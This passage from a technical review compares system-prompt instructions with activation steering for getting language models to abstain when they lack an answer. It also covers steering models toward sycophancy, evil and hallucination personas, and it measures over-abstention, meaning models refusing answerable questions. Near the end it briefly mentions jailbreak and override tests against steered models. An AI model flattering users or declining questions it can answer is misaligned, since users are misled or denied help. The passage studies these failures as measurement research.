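Any prompt fits this description, because the description is only a subtraction, but it lets us compare a prompt with a steering vector. At that layer, a fixed αv could replace the instruction only if every Δᵢ had the same direction and length.

Instructing Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic (to flatter and agree with the user) strongly changed the activations of some tokens and hardly changed those of others. The changes tended to be large at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery.

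An instruction to abstain may well follow a similar pattern, though Heyman and Vandeputte didn't test abstention. In the reply "Jane Austen", producing "Jane" commits the model to answering, so the instruction would matter most just before that token. A fixed vector added to every reply token keeps pushing the model towards doubt after the answer has begun, and may turn a plain answer into a hedged one. Adding the vector only to the prompt's tokens, as Hasanov and colleagues do, should reduce this risk.

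Heyman and Vandeputte then built a steering method that imitates the prompt:

h' = h + αλ(h)v

λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The factor λ(h) sets the steering strength for each token from that token's activation. Training fits v, w and b to bring the steered activations close to the prompted ones. In the persona tests, the training data included only coherent replies in which the prompt had worked, so the steering could in principle work better than the prompt it imitates.

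They tested the method on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). The table shows how strongly the replies expressed each trait, out of 100, when α was set so that the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
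| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength added 9 to 25 points when the vector was applied at one layer, but made little difference when it was applied at all layers, where fixed vectors beat the prompt on two of the three models. Heyman and Vandeputte found a likely reason. When they added a fixed vector at one layer, the changes in later layers came to resemble the uneven pattern that the prompt produces. A fixed vector is therefore uniform only at the layer where it is added, and later layers can still turn it into different effects on different questions.

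Steering did less well on more complex instructions. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, such as writing in a certain number of sections. Across four models, prompting produced the right format in 62% to 86% of replies, compared with 55% to 66% for token-specific steering at one layer and 11% to 19% for a fixed vector. The steering strength was not tuned in this test, which may have hurt the fixed vector's results. For several kinds of instruction, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, so a single direction probably can't reproduce what those prompts do.

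Part of the gap comes from details that a vector can't encode. Five of the 12 kinds of instruction include a number or another variable, and one vector can't encode both "two sections" and "three sections". Without those five, the best all-layer version beat the prompt on three of the four models. An abstention rule such as "Decline if the passage does not name the author" also contains such a detail. A vector can push the model towards the state it is usually in when evidence is missing, but it can't specify which evidence to look for.

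Combining the instruction and the vector worked better than using either alone. On three of the four models, the fixed vector by itself did little or nothing, yet adding it to the prompt raised accuracy on all four, by 6 to 16 points. Similarly, in TRAPSBench, a vector that hardly affected Qwen under a neutral prompt had a large effect once the prompt mentioned abstaining. In both cases, the prompt may specify the behaviour and the vector may make the model more likely to carry it out. That helps with format instructions, which the model should always follow, but with abstention it helps only on unanswerable questions and does harm on the rest.

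### Where an ungated vector over-abstains, and what a gate can restore

We can roughly predict the results by giving each question a single abstention score s. Suppose that s has a mean of 0 for answerable questions and 1.5 for unanswerable ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and that the model abstains when s is above 1.5. Then U is 50%, O is about 7% and d′ is 1.5.

An ungated push of 1 adds 1 to every score. U rises to 84% and O to 31%, while d′ stays the same. The new over-abstentions all come from answerable questions that scored between 0.5 and 1.5. The model was already closest to abstaining on these questions, such as those about obscure books it knows. It would still answer an easy question about *Pride and Prejudice* until α became much larger. A test that uses only famous names will therefore underestimate how much over-abstention an ungated vector causes.

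If we add a gate that depends on the same score, with g ≈ 0.12 at the answerable mean and g ≈ 0.88 at the unanswerable mean, the model abstains when s + g(s) is above 1.5, which happens when s is above about 0.9. That gives U = 73% and O = 18%. But an ungated push of 0.6 also moves the cut-off to 0.9 and gives the same rates. An ungated push can match any gate that rises with s, because such a gate never changes the order of the questions. A gate can't improve discrimination if it uses only what the model's decision already depends on.

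Such a gate can still be useful, because a typical answerable question receives a push of 0.12 with the gate and 0.6 without it. The smaller push should do less damage to the wording and accuracy of ordinary answers.

To improve discrimination, the gate needs information that the model isn't already using to decide. Suppose it could use a second signal that separates the two kinds of question equally well and whose errors are independent of the first. The best combination of the two would have

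d′ = √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1

and at O = 18%, U could reach about 89% instead of 73%. Signals inside one network usually overlap, so the real gain would be smaller. There is reason to expect some gain, since the detector that Lavi and colleagues built from activations identified unanswerable questions better than the models' own replies did.

A gate can also respond to the wrong feature of a question. In an experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, about 90% of the training examples came from one group of topics. The mean-based vector pointed largely towards those topics (cosine similarity 0.85), and its steering score fell by 46%. A gate that measured activations along such a vector would open for questions on those topics whether or not they had answers. The paper's method removes directions that other concepts share, and its score was much less affected.

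In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered the sentiment, topic, toxicity and readability of summaries, and tried switching the vector off at tokens where the model already showed more of the target property than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the text but weakened the control. Used for abstention, the same rule would turn the vector off for questions on which the model was about to abstain anyway and apply it at full strength to easy questions with known answers, so a gate meant to prevent over-abstention has to work the other way round.

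### Two views of what an instruction does

Mitra and Hasanov and colleagues argue, in different forms, that a prompt makes a model more cautious about everything, while steering preserves its judgement about when to abstain. The opposite view is that an instruction works through the model's understanding, because the prompt states a condition and the model can check whether the question meets it, whereas a vector contains no such condition.

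The calculation above supports part of the first view. A fixed push does not change the order of the questions, so it preserves the model's judgement, including its mistakes. An instruction can change the order, which may improve the model's judgement or make it worse.

With an instruction, LLaVA on UNK-VQA and Llama 3 8B abstained on nearly everything, but Qwen was selective on questions with incompatible answers. Most instructions probably cause some indiscriminate abstention and some selective abstention, in proportions that depend on the model and the wording.

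Comparing U and O at one operating point won't settle the matter, but three experiments could:

- **Measure the push.** Run each question with and without the instruction, and calculate how far the activation at the question's last token moves along an abstention direction. If the instruction adds 1.0 to both kinds of question, it is a global push. If it adds 0.3 to answerable questions and 1.0 to unanswerable ones, it widens the gap between them.
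- **Replace the instruction with its average.** Average the instruction's changes over many questions and add the result to the uninstructed model as a fixed vector. If this gives the same curve of U against O, the instruction was acting as a global push. If U is lower at the same O, the part that varied with the question was doing useful work.
- **Reverse the condition.** Tell the model to reply "I don't know" only if the passage does contain the answer. If the model only responds to the mention of "I don't know", U and O should rise together, as they would with the normal instruction. If it applies the condition, O should rise above U.

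The outcome of the second experiment is uncertain. Fixed vectors at all layers nearly matched the token-specific ones for personality traits, so an averaged instruction might work surprisingly well for abstention too. But it might work less well because a model should show a personality trait in every reply and abstain only in some.

### What the general comparisons add

Several larger studies compare prompting with steering on other behaviours. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, asking the models to work each concept into replies to unrelated instructions. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three.

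Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.543 for the best steering method, a trained vector called ReFT-r1. Mean-difference vectors averaged 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at one layer of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698) but scored far lower on the larger one. Mean-difference vectors were slightly better than prompting at detecting whether a text contained a concept, so the gap between detecting and steering also occurs outside abstention.

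That ranking is now out of date. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method outscored prompting by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller model and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one. But it made the smaller model's replies noticeably less relevant to the user's request. Yang and colleagues also tested this method, and none of the steering methods they tested beat prompting once they counted side effects.

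Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, varied how specific the target was. At the coarsest level, a target might be "show enthusiasm". The middle level adds a way of doing it, such as celebratory emphasis, and the finest level requires a particular word, such as "hooray". These are harmonic means out of 4, averaged here over three models and three kinds of target:

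| Method | Coarse | Middle | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Mean-difference vector | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Steering roughly matched the plain prompt at the coarse level and fell slightly behind at the middle one. At the fine level, the mean-difference vector failed almost completely. Replying with the exact word "unanswerable" is a fine target, unlike abstaining in general, which is a coarse one. A developer whose software depends on an exact reply should therefore put that reply in the prompt, even when using a vector to encourage abstention.

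Steering did best in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces*. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B, out of 2 for AxBench and out of 100 for the others:

| Method | AxBench | TruthfulQA | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompt | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| The paper's method | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

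TruthfulQA is the closest of these to abstention. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and its score is the share of truthful replies multiplied by the share of informative ones. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so a model that always abstained would score 0. The steered model's higher score shows that it gave more replies that were both truthful and informative, but not whether it would abstain at the right times.

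The prompt was also a weak baseline. It was one short instruction, and the paper's example, "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses", suits a topic such as fishing better than it suits truthfulness. Gemma did worse on TruthfulQA with this prompt than with no instruction. The steering methods' settings were tuned, and steering strength was chosen without cross-validation on the personality and emotion tests.

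These comparisons don't carry over directly to abstention, because they all reward a behaviour that should appear in every reply, so nothing in them corresponds to O. A fixed vector should work best under those conditions, so its losses there are a bad sign for ungated steering towards abstention, and its wins are weak evidence for it.

### Choosing between methods with equal scores

If an instruction and a vector reach the same U and O on held-out questions, a developer can choose between them on practical grounds. Access is often the first consideration, because a developer who can only send text to a company's model can't steer it. A developer also has to rebuild the vector when the model changes, but can reuse the instruction, though its effect needs retesting.

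Instructions and steering vectors both add little computation. A server can store the processed system prompt and reuse it, which avoids most of the work of processing the instruction again for each question. The added computation matters more when the prompt contains many solved examples or the model runs on a small device.

Yang and colleagues found that mean-difference vectors kept much of their effect with only a few labelled examples, while the token-specific method needed many more to approach its full strength.

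Steering's clearest practical advantage is that developers can adjust its strength, α. They can raise it slightly for medical questions and lower it for film trivia without writing and testing a new instruction for each setting. Developers still need to check each setting on answerable questions.

Stronger steering usually does more damage to a model's other abilities. In Braun and colleagues' experiments on 13 models, prompting had a negligible effect on summary quality. Strong steering first made the models invent facts that fitted the target, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and then made them repeat themselves. Strong steering towards abstention might similarly make a model claim that a passage doesn't name the author when it does.

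Moderate steering did better, and combining it with a prompt gave the best balance between control and quality. On Gemma 3 12B, shifting the sentiment by about half a point on a scale from −1 to 1 took a steering strength of about 1.5 with steering alone and 0.5 with a matching prompt. This is another reason to choose α again after adding the instruction to the prompt.

Side effects can also grow on unfamiliar inputs while the intended effect stays steady. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength in English and then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B, with each change measured on a scale from 0 to 2.

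| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Token-specific steering, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The mean-difference vector added as much of the concept in the new languages as in English, but it reduced relevance more than twice as much. If abstention behaves the same way, U could look stable on held-out questions while over-abstention and garbled text increase.

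A system prompt's influence can fade as a conversation gets longer, whereas a developer can add a vector at every turn. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* tests this with 30 conversations of 20 turns on Qwen3-8B. The share of replies that were fluent and still contained the target concept fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% with the paper's steering method. With so few conversations, the 9-point difference at the end could easily be chance. The prompted replies stayed fluent but lost the concept, while the steered ones kept the concept but became less fluent.

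An ordinary mean-difference vector did much worse, falling from 36% to 10% as the model began repeating itself. Each steered reply becomes part of the context for the next one, so the effects of constant steering can build up. A model steered to abstain might correctly decline one question and then keep declining follow-up questions it could answer.

The users in that test never objected to the model's behaviour. Someone who asks for a fact and gets "I don't know" may well reply, "Just give me your best guess." This contradicts the system prompt, and the model may follow the user instead. A user can't contradict a vector, but the request still changes the activations to which the developer adds the vector, and a strong enough request can outweigh a fixed addition. In the two tests of user pressure described earlier, Mitra's attempted overrides and Vasisht and colleagues' jailbreaks, steering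 failed more often than the instruction did. Neither test involved missing knowledge, so a developer who needs the model to keep abstaining under pressure should include a request to guess in all four cells.
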